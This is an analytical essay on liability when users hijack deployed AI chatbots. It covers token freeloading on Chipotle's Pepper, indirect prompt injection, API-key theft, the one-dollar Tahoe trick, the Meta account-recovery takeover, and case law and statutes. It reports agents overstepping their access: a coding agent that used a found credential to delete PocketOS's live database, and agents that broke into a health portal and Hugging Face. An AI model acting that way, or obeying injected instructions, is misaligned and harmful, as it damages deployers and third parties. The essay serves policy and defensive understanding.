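# Who should bear the costs when users hijack deployed AI applications

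## How AI applications are hijacked and what losses follow

A deployed AI application is a product that a company builds on a language model (software that reads text and writes replies) and opens to the public. Support chats on retailers' websites are the most common kind, and others include shopping assistants and account-recovery tools. The company sets up the application for a limited job. Hijacking means making it do something the company did not intend, for the hijacker's own benefit. Some hijackers want free computing, while others want to buy a car for a dollar or take over a stranger's account. There is no settled rule on who should bear the resulting losses.

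The company that released the application to the public could pay for the loss, because it chose what the tool could do. The company that supplied the model could pay a share, because the model departed from its instructions. The hijacker could pay, or the parties could split the loss according to how careless each was, perhaps with a ceiling on what any one of them owes. Much depends on how the parties deal with one another and on the kind of loss.

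### Who pays whom

The model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, makes the language model or sells access to it. The deployer builds the model into an application and offers it to others. The end user is anyone who uses the application, honestly or not. Deployers often buy a ready-made chatbot from a software vendor, so a restaurant chain, for example, may never have dealt with the maker of the model behind its support chat.

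The end user usually pays nothing, while the deployer pays the provider by the token, a small piece of text. O'Brien (2026) explains in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* that a token is about three quarters of a word. A 300-word answer therefore comes to about 400 tokens. The deployer also pays for the question and everything else the application sends with it, including the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions. The application places this prompt ahead of the conversation, and the user normally does not see it.

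The user of an AI application decides how much to consume, but the operator pays for it. Singh (2026), writing from inside the payments company Stripe in *AI companies must watch out for freeloaders burning tokens for free*, puts it this way: "Every prompt has a price." This mismatch does little harm in an ordinary support chat, since hardly anyone wants to discuss a missing parcel for longer than necessary. It becomes a problem when the same chat can produce something valuable that is unrelated to parcels.

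Not every deployer pays by the token, however. In CIO.com's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), Gartner analyst Nader Henein says that most large organisations either have an "all you can eat" plan or run their models internally. Under a flat plan, the provider absorbs the cost of the extra computing, at least until the contract comes up for renewal. A deployer that runs its own model loses capacity on its own machines. The existing contract therefore determines who initially pays for the hijacked usage.

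### Three routes to a loss

Off-purpose use is using an application's model for unrelated work. CIO.com reproduced examples in which Amazon's customer-service bot did a small coding task or gave a full recipe for spaghetti bolognese. Off-purpose users often have no instruction to override. A system prompt that tells a model to be a helpful customer service agent does not forbid writing Python, and a model trained to be helpful will often do it. Nik Kale, a member of the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, described the system prompt to CIO.com as "a suggestion, not an enforcement mechanism". Even an explicit ban is weak, because the model receives the deployer's instructions and the user's message as text in the same stream, and only its training inclines it to rank one above the other.

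Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. It is direct when the user types it, and indirect when it sits in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The British government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, gives the example of instructions hidden in an image attached to an email. Indirect injection complicates any rule that makes users bear the costs, because a customer who innocently asks an assistant to summarise a page may trigger an attack written by the page's author, who is not a user of the application.

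Sources use these terms differently. CIO.com treats off-purpose use as essentially a form of prompt injection, while CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) calls it jailbreaking, a term that *AI Insights* reserves for attempts to get around a model's safety limits. One incident can be both off-purpose use and prompt injection, because the first term refers to the hijacker's goal and the second to the technique. An attacker may also send expensive requests only to run up the deployer's bill, which security specialists call "denial of wallet".

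Key theft, known as LLMjacking, bypasses the application. Software that calls a paid model identifies itself with a credential, usually an API key, and the provider bills the credential's owner. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes thieves who infect computers with malware and copy API keys and session tokens (which keep a browser logged in and are unrelated to the tokens that providers bill for). The thief never opens the support chat, so the system prompt and any limits inside the application do not apply. The invoice can look just like one for heavy off-purpose use, though the sums can be much larger and the cause is a leaked credential, not a loosely designed chatbot.

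### Chipotle's Pepper

The best-known case of people using an AI application for something other than its purpose involves Pepper, a chatbot that the restaurant chain Chipotle launched in 2020 to take orders through Facebook Messenger. In March 2026 Nishant Hooda, the chief executive of Docket, posted images on LinkedIn of the bot answering coding questions. Docket sells tools for testing chatbots, so Hooda had a commercial interest in the subject. On 24 March CX Foundation reported that Chipotle had since stopped the bot from engaging in irrelevant conversations.

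CIO.com reported on 9 April that Sally Evans, Chipotle's external communications manager, called the viral post "Photoshopped" and said that Pepper "neither uses gen AI nor has the ability to code". She did not respond when CIO.com asked what Pepper did use and why the company thought the image was fake. The post's apparent author did not reply to CIO.com either.

According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, developer Maksim Soltan worked out how Chipotle's chatbot, Pepper, communicated with its server and built a version that other software could use. Rob Dezendorf, a technologist in Brooklyn, then connected Pepper to OpenCode, a free coding tool, and published the result as ChipotlAI Max. Anyone who installed it could work in a normal coding program while Pepper supplied the answers. Chipotle soon changed its product to shut off that access. By early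 June the project had 824 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Dezendorf's page there invited others to do the same to more companies' bots.

Evans's denial conflicts with the later account. If Pepper could not write code, connecting it to a coding tool would have been pointless, and Chipotle would have had no access to shut off. The denial still has some support. Gizmodo reports that Pepper runs on Amelia, a conversation system from the software company IPsoft, and contrasts it with newer bots built on ChatGPT. A particular screenshot could also be forged even if the bot really did what it shows. Gizmodo did not report a test of its own or mention the denial. Most likely, Pepper did write code, and the denial was either mistaken or true of only one image. Chipotle holds the conversation logs that would settle the matter but has not published them, which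 makes it hard to apply any rule that divides losses by fault.

### What an off-purpose request costs

No bill from the Pepper episode has become public, but Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor at Baruch College, told Gizmodo that the activity did not meaningfully affect Chipotle's costs.

Kale estimated for CIO.com that a normal exchange about an order or opening hours uses 200 to 300 tokens, while a request to write a short program uses more than 2,000. Published prices differ widely between models, and providers generally charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. For illustration, the table uses an assumed price of $10 per million tokens for both, which is not any provider's rate, and the costs scale in proportion to it. The last row is based on an assumed 50,000 tokens for a request from a connected coding tool, since such tools tend to send whole files and the earlier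 conversation with each new question.

| Type of request | Tokens | Cost of one | 10,000 a day | A year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support question | 250 | $0.0025 | $25 | $9,125 |
| Off-purpose coding question | 2,000 | $0.02 | $200 | $73,000 |
| Request from a connected coding tool | 50,000 | $0.50 | $5,000 | $1,825,000 |

Few deployers would see every request go off-purpose, so suppose 5% of the 10,000 daily requests come from freeloaders. Those 500 requests use a million tokens, and the 9,500 legitimate requests use about 2.4 million. The freeloaders then account for 30% of the bill, and at 8% of traffic they would account for 41%. This agrees with Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, who told CIO.com that 5% to 8% of traffic can consume a quarter or more of what a company spends on running the model. But the million tokens cost $10 a day, so Kale's warning that freeloaders could "blow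 a material hole" in an AI budget holds only for deployers with far more traffic or much more expensive models.

Kale's tenfold gap may also be too wide. If every request carries 1,500 tokens of system prompt and company documents, the totals become 1,750 and 3,500 tokens, and the off-purpose request uses twice as much. However, many current models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for that too, which would widen the gap.

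Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group doubts that many people will bother, because ChatGPT has a free version and a company chatbot is "probably the worst tool for this". Kale replied that free services soon cut off heavy users, whereas company bots are often unmetered and run more capable models. St-Maurice is probably right about people typing into a chat window, which is inconvenient. But ChipotlAI Max removed that inconvenience, and its users were programmers with a steady need for tokens. The table's last row fits their case better than Kale's figures do.

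### Four kinds of loss

The usage bill is the most visible loss, but for most deployers it is unlikely to be the most serious.

Hijackers can also use chatbots to obtain bad deals and refunds. In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a former employee of X, tricked a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell him a 2024 Tahoe SUV for one dollar. The dealership did not honour the agreement, according to CX Foundation. An honest customer is in a stronger position. When Air Canada's chatbot offered a traveller a discount that the airline then refused, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and lost in small claims court. Companies have much less time to refuse a bad deal when a chatbot can issue refunds than when it can only talk, because the money may be gone before anyone looks.

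The third kind is harm to outsiders, people who took no part in the conversation. In March 2026 Meta announced that it was extending its AI support assistant, which could reset passwords, to all Facebook and Instagram accounts, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Attackers found that they could have the assistant add a new email address to someone else's Instagram account, then use that address to take over the account. At the end of May they defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images, the security site Krebs on Security (2026) reported. The hackers also claimed to have seized short account names, which collectors prize, that could resell for more than half a million dollars.

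The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected by the Meta breach, which began on 17 April and was discovered 44 days later, on 31 May. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, gives about 34,000 users affected and roughly 20,000 accounts compromised. The figures are compatible if Meta's official count covers only the compromised accounts. *Incident Notification* (2026), Meta's letter to Nebraska's attorney general, counts users whose passwords someone had reset through the AI tool, who had no two-factor login (a second proof of identity beyond the password), and whose accounts an intruder had probably entered. Meta called this count an upper bound. Intruders could have read private messages, birth dates and contact details.

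Meta and its critics disagree about what failed. The company wrote in the same letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and that a bug in separate code had left the system without a proper check that the email address belonged to the account. Schneier (2026) argued in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*, posted the day before the letter, that language-model chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this job, and that tricks of this sort "cannot be blocked as a class". Meta's explanation shields its AI product from blame, but it also fits this incident better, because an ordinary check outside the model would have refused the stranger's address however persuasive the request. Schneier's point applies to deployers who rely on the model to tell owners from impostors. The incident most resembles direct prompt injection, but the attackers did not have to override any instruction,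 because the tool did for a stranger what it was meant to do for the owner.

The fourth kind of loss is the cost of investigation and repair. Meta switched off the tool, cancelled the outstanding reset links, put the affected accounts through a mandatory security check and began reviewing similar recovery systems. It also had to notify users and state regulators. Chipotle had far less at stake but still had to change its product. Neither company has published what the work cost.

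In minor cases, the repair can easily cost more than the misuse. A day of an engineer's time is likely to cost more than a month of freeloading at $10 a day. *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), a column that followed the CIO.com report, suggested that companies may do best to ignore the freeloaders and focus on serving customers. That advice is sound if only the tokens are at risk. But St-Maurice worried in the CIO.com report that a bot that writes code for strangers may do other things as well. A deployer cannot rule that out without investigating.

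Hijacking can also embarrass the company that deployed the application, and no rule can shift that loss to someone else. In January 2024, a customer of the parcel company DPD got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad DPD was. People ridiculed DPD, and would have done so under any contract.

### Why one rule may not suit all four

Lawyers and economists often look for the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented a loss most cheaply. Guido Calabresi developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Suppose a hijack will cause a loss of $1,000, which the deployer could prevent for $50 and the provider for $400. If the law makes the deployer bear the loss, the deployer will spend $50 to prevent it. If the provider must bear it, the provider will spend $400, unless it can pay the deployer to act instead. The least-cost avoider need not be the party most to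 blame, because the test concerns incentives. The hijacker could avoid the whole loss at no cost, but liability deters only hijackers who can be identified and have money to pay.

The easiest precaution depends on the type of loss. On Instagram, two-factor login would probably have protected any individual victim, and the hackers said their method failed against accounts that had it, according to Krebs on Security. But no user could know who would be a target, so every user would have had to turn it on, whereas Meta was missing a single check. If a chatbot agrees to sell a car for one dollar, the dealership can still refuse to hand over the keys. Bills for off-purpose usage are a harder case because the deployer knows what its chatbot is for and the provider measures usage, so each has only part of the information needed to notice the misuse.

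The losses also differ in how much is really lost and whether money can repair it. A usage bill includes the provider's profit margin. A provider that cancels a $200 bill gives up $200 in revenue, but the only real resources lost are the computing behind it. A dispute over the bill is therefore partly about whether the provider should profit from sales its customer never wanted. When a dealership refuses a one-dollar sale, nothing is lost, and the hijacker merely fails to gain. But when a stranger reads an outsider's private messages, the harm is real and no refund undoes it. A liability limit in the contract between provider and deployer also does not ordinarily bind outsiders who never signed it.

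Repair costs raise a different problem because the company that owns the faulty system decides how much to spend. It has little reason to economise if it can pass on the whole bill, but if it must pay for all the repairs while other people suffer the harm, it has a reason not to look hard for faults.

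## The view that the deployer should pay

The usual argument for charging the deployer starts from its choices. A retailer that opens a support chat has picked the model, written the standing instructions, and decided whether customers must log in and whether the chat can issue refunds or only discuss them. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that an AI system can work out its own steps towards a goal, but people supply the access that lets those steps do damage. The deployer hands over the credentials and sets the transaction limits.

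The deployer also profits. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group, wrote in support of a state bill on AI liability, "Those who reap the benefits of AI must also accept the risks and responsibilities". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a staff analysis that quotes the group, adds that immunity from liability "disincentivizes careful planning". Meta's account-recovery assistant illustrates the worry. A company that lets software reset passwords saves on support staff, but when the software gives an intruder an account, its owner suffers. Unless the company has to pay for that harm, it has too little reason to check the software.

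### Schneier's agency argument

Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders put this view into legal terms in a June 2026 essay. Their central claim is that "AI agents are agents of the person or organization that deploys them", and that the law should treat them as such. In law, an agent is someone who acts for another, the principal, as a sales representative acts for a manufacturer. The Guardian published the essay as *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, and Schneier posted it on his own site as *AI and Liability*.

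Schneier and Sanders start from a German ruling that made Google liable for its AI search summaries, and compare AI with human workers. A company that hired people to write summaries would be responsible for their errors, and a company whose human agent signed contracts in its name would have to honour them. If software's mistakes cost a company nothing, they argue, it has a reason to replace its writers, lawyers and doctors with software that is cheaper and can be blamed for errors. They call this "a massive handout to companies".

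The analogy between a chatbot and a human agent fits current law only loosely. The common-law definition of agency in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) requires a consensual relationship between two persons, in which one acts subject to the other's control. A chatbot is not a person and cannot consent. It also cannot be sued, whereas a careless human agent is usually liable alongside the employer. The essay is better read as a proposal, and a modest one, since courts seem to be heading the same way. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects courts to refuse to treat AI as an independent legal actor and to ask whether the deployer authorised its conduct, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

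No deployer authorises a hijacking, but agency law has long dealt with human agents who exceed their instructions. A company must honour an unauthorised deal if its own conduct led the other party to reasonably believe that the agent had the power to make it. An employer is also liable for employees' carelessness in the course of their job. If a help-desk clerk gave an impostor access to a customer's account, the clerk would be doing assigned work badly, and the employer would normally be liable. Meta's assistant was in much the same position as that clerk, so the analogy favours the account holders. It gives much less support to a hijacker, who knows that the company never agreed.

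Agency reasoning can also expose the deployer's vendor to direct liability. PYMNTS reports that a court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that its tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The California committee and Schneier and Sanders rely on *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

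Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, but under the policy on that page, customers could not claim the reduction after travelling. An airline representative told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a return ticket for $845.38.

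Moffatt applied for the reduction on 17 November, and months of emails followed. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link. The airline still refused to pay, and Moffatt claimed $880.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Taken literally, this would have excused the airline for anything its human staff told customers. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who heard the claim, wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". Schneier quotes the "separate legal entity" phrase as the airline's own argument, but it is Rivers's paraphrase, and Air Canada may never have put its case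 so bluntly.

Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly gave wrong or misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and suffered a loss as a result. On reliance, Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was accurate and another was not.

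With the reduction the flights would have cost $979.48. Rivers awarded the difference, $650.88, plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to ten dollars more than the total from which Rivers subtracted, so Moffatt seems to have come away slightly short.)

The decision is famous, but it came from a minor forum. The tribunal is an online body that hears small claims of up to $5,000, according to the law firm AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Rivers decided the case on written submissions, and Moffatt had no lawyer while an employee represented the airline. No court has to follow the result, and judges can review the tribunal's rulings, as in the Supreme Court of British Columbia's *Air Passenger Rights v. WestJet Airlines Ltd* (2025).

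The case also did not test the arguments that a better-prepared company would bring. Air Canada said that its tariff, the standard contract with passengers, protected it, but never produced the relevant part, so Rivers had no disclaimer to rule on. Rivers found a lack of reasonable care without any account of how the airline had tested the chatbot, and a deployer with good test records might do better. The airline did not even say what kind of chatbot it was. Moffatt used it 19 days before ChatGPT was released, so it may well have been an older type that repeated wording written by an employee. Most importantly, Moffatt asked an honest question. The ruling is good evidence of how an adjudicator will treat a misled customer, but it gives little support to someone who set out to mislead the chatbot.

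### Laws against blaming the machine

California has since written a similar principle into statute. Assembly Bill 316, by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, passed its final Assembly vote by 78 to 0 and became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. Under the section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that a plaintiff blames for harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

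The prohibition is narrow. The Judiciary Committee's analysis identified no defendant who had won with the forbidden argument, and the only attempt it cited was Air Canada's. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill might exclude all evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to foreseeability or someone else's fault. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature (2025), Senate amendments of 2 September clarified which defences and evidence remained. The enacted text lets defendants contest causation and foreseeability and present evidence of comparative fault, meaning the carelessness of others. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

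If a California shop's hijacked chatbot leaks an outsider's address and the outsider sues, AB 316 bars the shop from arguing that the chatbot acted on its own. The shop can still argue that a criminal caused the leak by a method nobody could have foreseen, and that the model's maker had left the model too easy to fool. The maker can't blame the chatbot either, since AB 316 covers those who develop AI as well as those who use it. The law therefore only partly supports the view that the deployer should pay, because it doesn't settle which company is responsible for the costs.

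Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, took a similar view at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. He was answering a question about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government health portal. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) quotes him as promising to resist the "anthropomorphizing of these tools" and concluding that "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct." Ferguson said that companies often announced that an agent had broken loose when the audit trail, the record of what the agent did and on whose instructions, showed otherwise. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, he also thought it was too early for new laws and wanted the FTC to enforce the ones it already had.

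These remarks are a statement of intent, and Brinsa points out that no rule, statute or court holding supports them. Ferguson also told senators in April that the FTC should not become "the general all-purpose AI regulator", as Hughes (2026) reported in *US FTC shouldn’t be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*.

The hammer comparison fits hijacking poorly in any case. When a stranger turns a shop's chatbot against someone, the stranger wields the hammer, and the shop at most left it on the counter. One possible test for that situation comes from the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake customer reviews. Ferguson dissented from the case as a commissioner in 2024. Brinsa summarises the dissent as holding that the seller of a product with lawful uses is at fault only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will break the law with it. The FTC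 set the Rytr order aside in December 2025. By the same standard, a deployer that ignored reports of its assistant resetting passwords for strangers would be at fault, and one that met a wholly new trick might not be.

### Bargains won by trickery

Schneier's contract analogy, in which a company must honour what its agent signs, does not entitle Chris Bakke to the Chevrolet Tahoe for a dollar, because the contract would not have survived even if a human salesman had signed it. Most common-law systems do not let a buyer hold a seller to an offer that the buyer knew was a mistake. Under section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a respected summary of US law, a party can cancel a contract over a basic and costly mistake if the other side had reason to know of it, unless the mistaken party bore the risk.

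The leading English case is *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939). The sellers offered 30,000 Argentine hare skins at a price per pound that they had meant as a price per skin. About three skins make a pound, so the offer was roughly a third of the intended price. The judge found that the buyer must have realised the mistake, and he refused to enforce the deal. Singapore's Court of Appeal applied the same principle to an online shop in *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005). The shop had accidentally listed laser printers worth S$3,854 at S$66, and six buyers had ordered more than 1,600 of them. The court found that the buyers knew of the error, so it did not enforce their orders.

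A hijacker is in a worse position than those buyers, who only noticed someone else's mistake. Bakke wrote the instructions that produced the one-dollar price. The reliance test in Moffatt leads to the same result, because nobody can reasonably rely on a promise they manipulated a chatbot into making.

Smaller bargains are harder to judge. Suppose a chatbot may offer discounts of up to 15%, and a customer who haggles politely gets 30%. The customer has no reason to suspect a limit, since shops do sometimes offer 30%. The deployer should probably have to honour that price, because it accepted the risk of mistakes when it let software that is known to err set prices. It should probably also have to honour a price that an honest customer gets because of someone else's indirect injection, unless the price is so low that it is obviously an error.

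The rule also becomes uncertain when software does the buying. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs on a cryptocurrency exchange had struck deals at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed them. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer behind the program that profited had known, found that he had not foreseen anyone trading by mistake at such prices, and ruled against the exchange. By that reasoning, a buyer might keep the bargain if their shopping agent talked a chatbot into an absurd price without their knowledge. But the programs in that case followed fixed rules, and a language model that improvises tactics may call for a different answer.

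### The usage bill and the small deployer

When people use a chatbot for something other than its purpose, the deployer has nobody to compensate, because those users lose nothing and a provider that charges by the token earns more. AB 316 has little bearing here, because an unpaid invoice is a debt, not a harm that an AI system caused. The agency analogy suggests that the deployer should pay, much as an employer pays wages for hours that a stranger wasted. But the deployer's bill can be much larger, because a chatbot can serve thousands of strangers at once, while an employee can lose only a working day.

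The incentive argument is weaker too, since the deployer already suffers the loss, but it still has some force. If providers cancelled every bill that a customer blamed on hijackers, deployers would have little reason to set limits, and some would pass off their own heavy use as a hijack.

The most serious objection to the deployer view comes from small companies. A model's training determines how easily users can talk it out of its instructions, and a shop with five employees can neither inspect that training nor repair it. The bill could ruin the shop overnight. A script that sent two coding-tool requests a second from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. would make 72,000 requests and, at the $0.50 each assumed earlier, cost $36,000.

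Defenders of the view can reply that the shop does not need to repair the model, because it can limit what the application can do. Constantin (2026), in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, quotes Mick McNeil, whose start-up sells banks a system for controlling AI agents, as saying of injections that "we design on the assumption that one will get through". His product gives an agent only the tools and data that an administrator has approved, and can require a named person to sign off important steps. McNeil has a product to sell, but admitting that no vendor can catch every injection does little to help him sell it.

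An accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, shows why access matters more than instructions. In April 2026 a coding agent there found a credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database in about nine seconds. Brinsa reports that PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules. Nobody had hijacked the agent, but a hijacker could have used the same credential. The cloud platform did not require a second confirmation, so the deployer was not the only party that could have prevented the loss.

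The shop can limit spending in the same way, by having its own software count requests before passing them to the model. A daily ceiling of $50, twice the cost of 10,000 ordinary support questions, would cut the night's loss from $36,000 to $50. The script would reach that ceiling in under a minute, leaving honest customers without chat until the next day, but that would hurt the shop far less than a $36,000 bill. A login or a limit per visitor would help keep the chat available, though it would slightly inconvenience everyone.

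The reply fails where the shop rents a ready-made chatbot and the vendor offers no spending limit. The shop's contract may let it recover the money from the vendor, but Frankfurt Kurnit warns that such contracts "do not bind consumers or regulators", so the shop would have to answer an injured customer's claim first. A spending limit also doesn't prevent wrong answers given within the budget. The shop can still switch the chatbot off, and should if it expects to lose more than the chatbot is worth. The risk of loss depends partly on how easily users can manipulate the model, which only the provider can change.

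## The view that the model provider should pay a share

If a model follows a user's instructions over those of the business that deployed it, the provider's training is part of the cause. On this view, the provider should pay part of the loss and the deployer should pay the rest.

### What only the provider can do

A provider can repair a weakness for all its customers at once. In the earlier example, a deployer could prevent a hijack for $50 and the provider for $400, which made the deployer the cheaper choice. But if a hundred deployers had the same weakness, they would spend $5,000 in total, while the provider could protect them all for $400. This comparison assumes that the provider's repair works as well as the deployers' precautions, which is doubtful for prompt injection.

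The provider also sees more than any one customer. When a script tries the same trick on 300 shops, each shop sees a few odd conversations, while the provider processes all of them and could spot the pattern. It can't always do so, because some customers' contracts stop it from keeping their conversations.

Hijacked usage also earns the provider money. If the computing behind the small shop's $36,000 night cost the provider half that amount, the provider would make $18,000 from an attack it was well placed to notice. Providers still have reasons to stop hijacks, since a ruined customer stops buying, but less reason to hurry than a company that loses money on every request. A modest remedy is to let the provider charge only what the computing cost. The shop would then owe $18,000, which is enough to make it set a spending limit, and the provider would gain nothing from the attack.

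### A flaw that may be permanent

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* why prompt injection is so hard to prevent. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a web form and the website's database carries them out. Programmers learned to stop this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C concluded that prompt injection attacks "may never be totally mitigated".

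Both sides can use his argument. He places the flaw in the model, where no deployer can fix it, but he advises the people who build applications to restrict the system's actions with ordinary code, and perhaps not to use a language model at all if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also recalls that attacks on databases peaked around 2010, and that a decade of breaches led to better defaults. Suppliers usually choose the defaults, which is a reason to make them bear some of the losses.

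OpenAI took a similar position two weeks later, writing about its Atlas browser that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*). The same post, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), describes automated attackers that look for weaknesses so that the company can patch them before criminals find them. So a provider can reduce the risk even if it cannot remove it, and liability would give it a reason to reduce it further. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a group that publishes software security guidance, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

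OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams, which nobody expects to disappear. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that this comparison moves responsibility onto users, because people can learn to recognise scams but only OpenAI can find a technical fix for its model. The objection is fair to users but leaves out what deployers can do.

A sharper complaint comes from secureagentics, a newsletter on AI agent security, which accuses providers of shipping products with "known, unfixable security flaws" and then disclaiming liability in their terms of service. Its author met a chief executive who wrongly assumed that the provider would be responsible if a model went rogue. The author accepts that a hammer's manufacturer owes nothing to someone who hits their own thumb, but argues that a model is different because it reads outside text and can mistake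 it for instructions.

Selling a product with a known danger is not wrong in itself, and a deployer that has read the warning can price in the risk or decline it. That is a decent reason to leave the usage bill with the deployer, but it doesn't apply to outsiders who never saw the terms. In Britain, an outsider's complaint about leaked personal data would normally go to the deployer, which data protection law treats as the party in control. Yet according to secureagentics, the country's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has conceded that leaving governance to end users is "unlikely to be workable in all cases" and has suggested that suppliers may eventually have to build in stronger controls.

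### Strict liability and negligence

People who agree that providers should pay something disagree about when. Under negligence, an injured person must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. American judges sometimes express reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a party is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was.

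Suppose that hijacks of one provider's model cause $10 million of harm a year. Spending $2 million on extra training would prevent $6 million of it, and spending a further $5 million would prevent only $1 million more. Under a negligence rule, the provider spends the first $2 million, which counts as reasonable care, and owes nothing for the remaining $4 million of harm. Under strict liability, it also spends only $2 million, because the further training costs more than it saves, but it pays for the remaining $4 million too.

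The two rules therefore lead to the same training but differ in who pays for the remaining accidents. Steven Shavell pointed out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that a company that pays for these accidents also has a reason to do less of a dangerous activity. A provider that had to pay might charge more for models that control payments, or refuse to sell them for that purpose. The choice of rule matters more here than usual because careful design leaves few accidents with most products but may leave many with prompt injection.

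In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would have to prove careless testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is hard while the industry has few agreed standards of care. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

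Anat Lior of Drexel University told Axios that courts need not understand a model's inner workings to find fault. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer that something went wrong. That inference is less useful after a hijack. If a shop's chatbot gives a stranger someone's address, it has plainly failed, but the fault could lie in the model or in the shop's lack of an identity check. Lior said that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for the companies that host and deploy their models.

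Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability was gaining support by October 2026. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. His idea concerns models that attack unprompted, not chatbots that a stranger misuses.

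The European Parliament split over the issue the same month. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Socialist and Green members wanted new rules, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, argued that the EU's AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. But a hijacked chatbot fails because someone attacks it, so it is closer to a lock that a burglar has picked. Whether such a lock is defective depends on how much security its buyers could expect.

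### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU already has a no-fault rule for defective products and is about to extend it to software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed a one-day gap between the old law and the new one.

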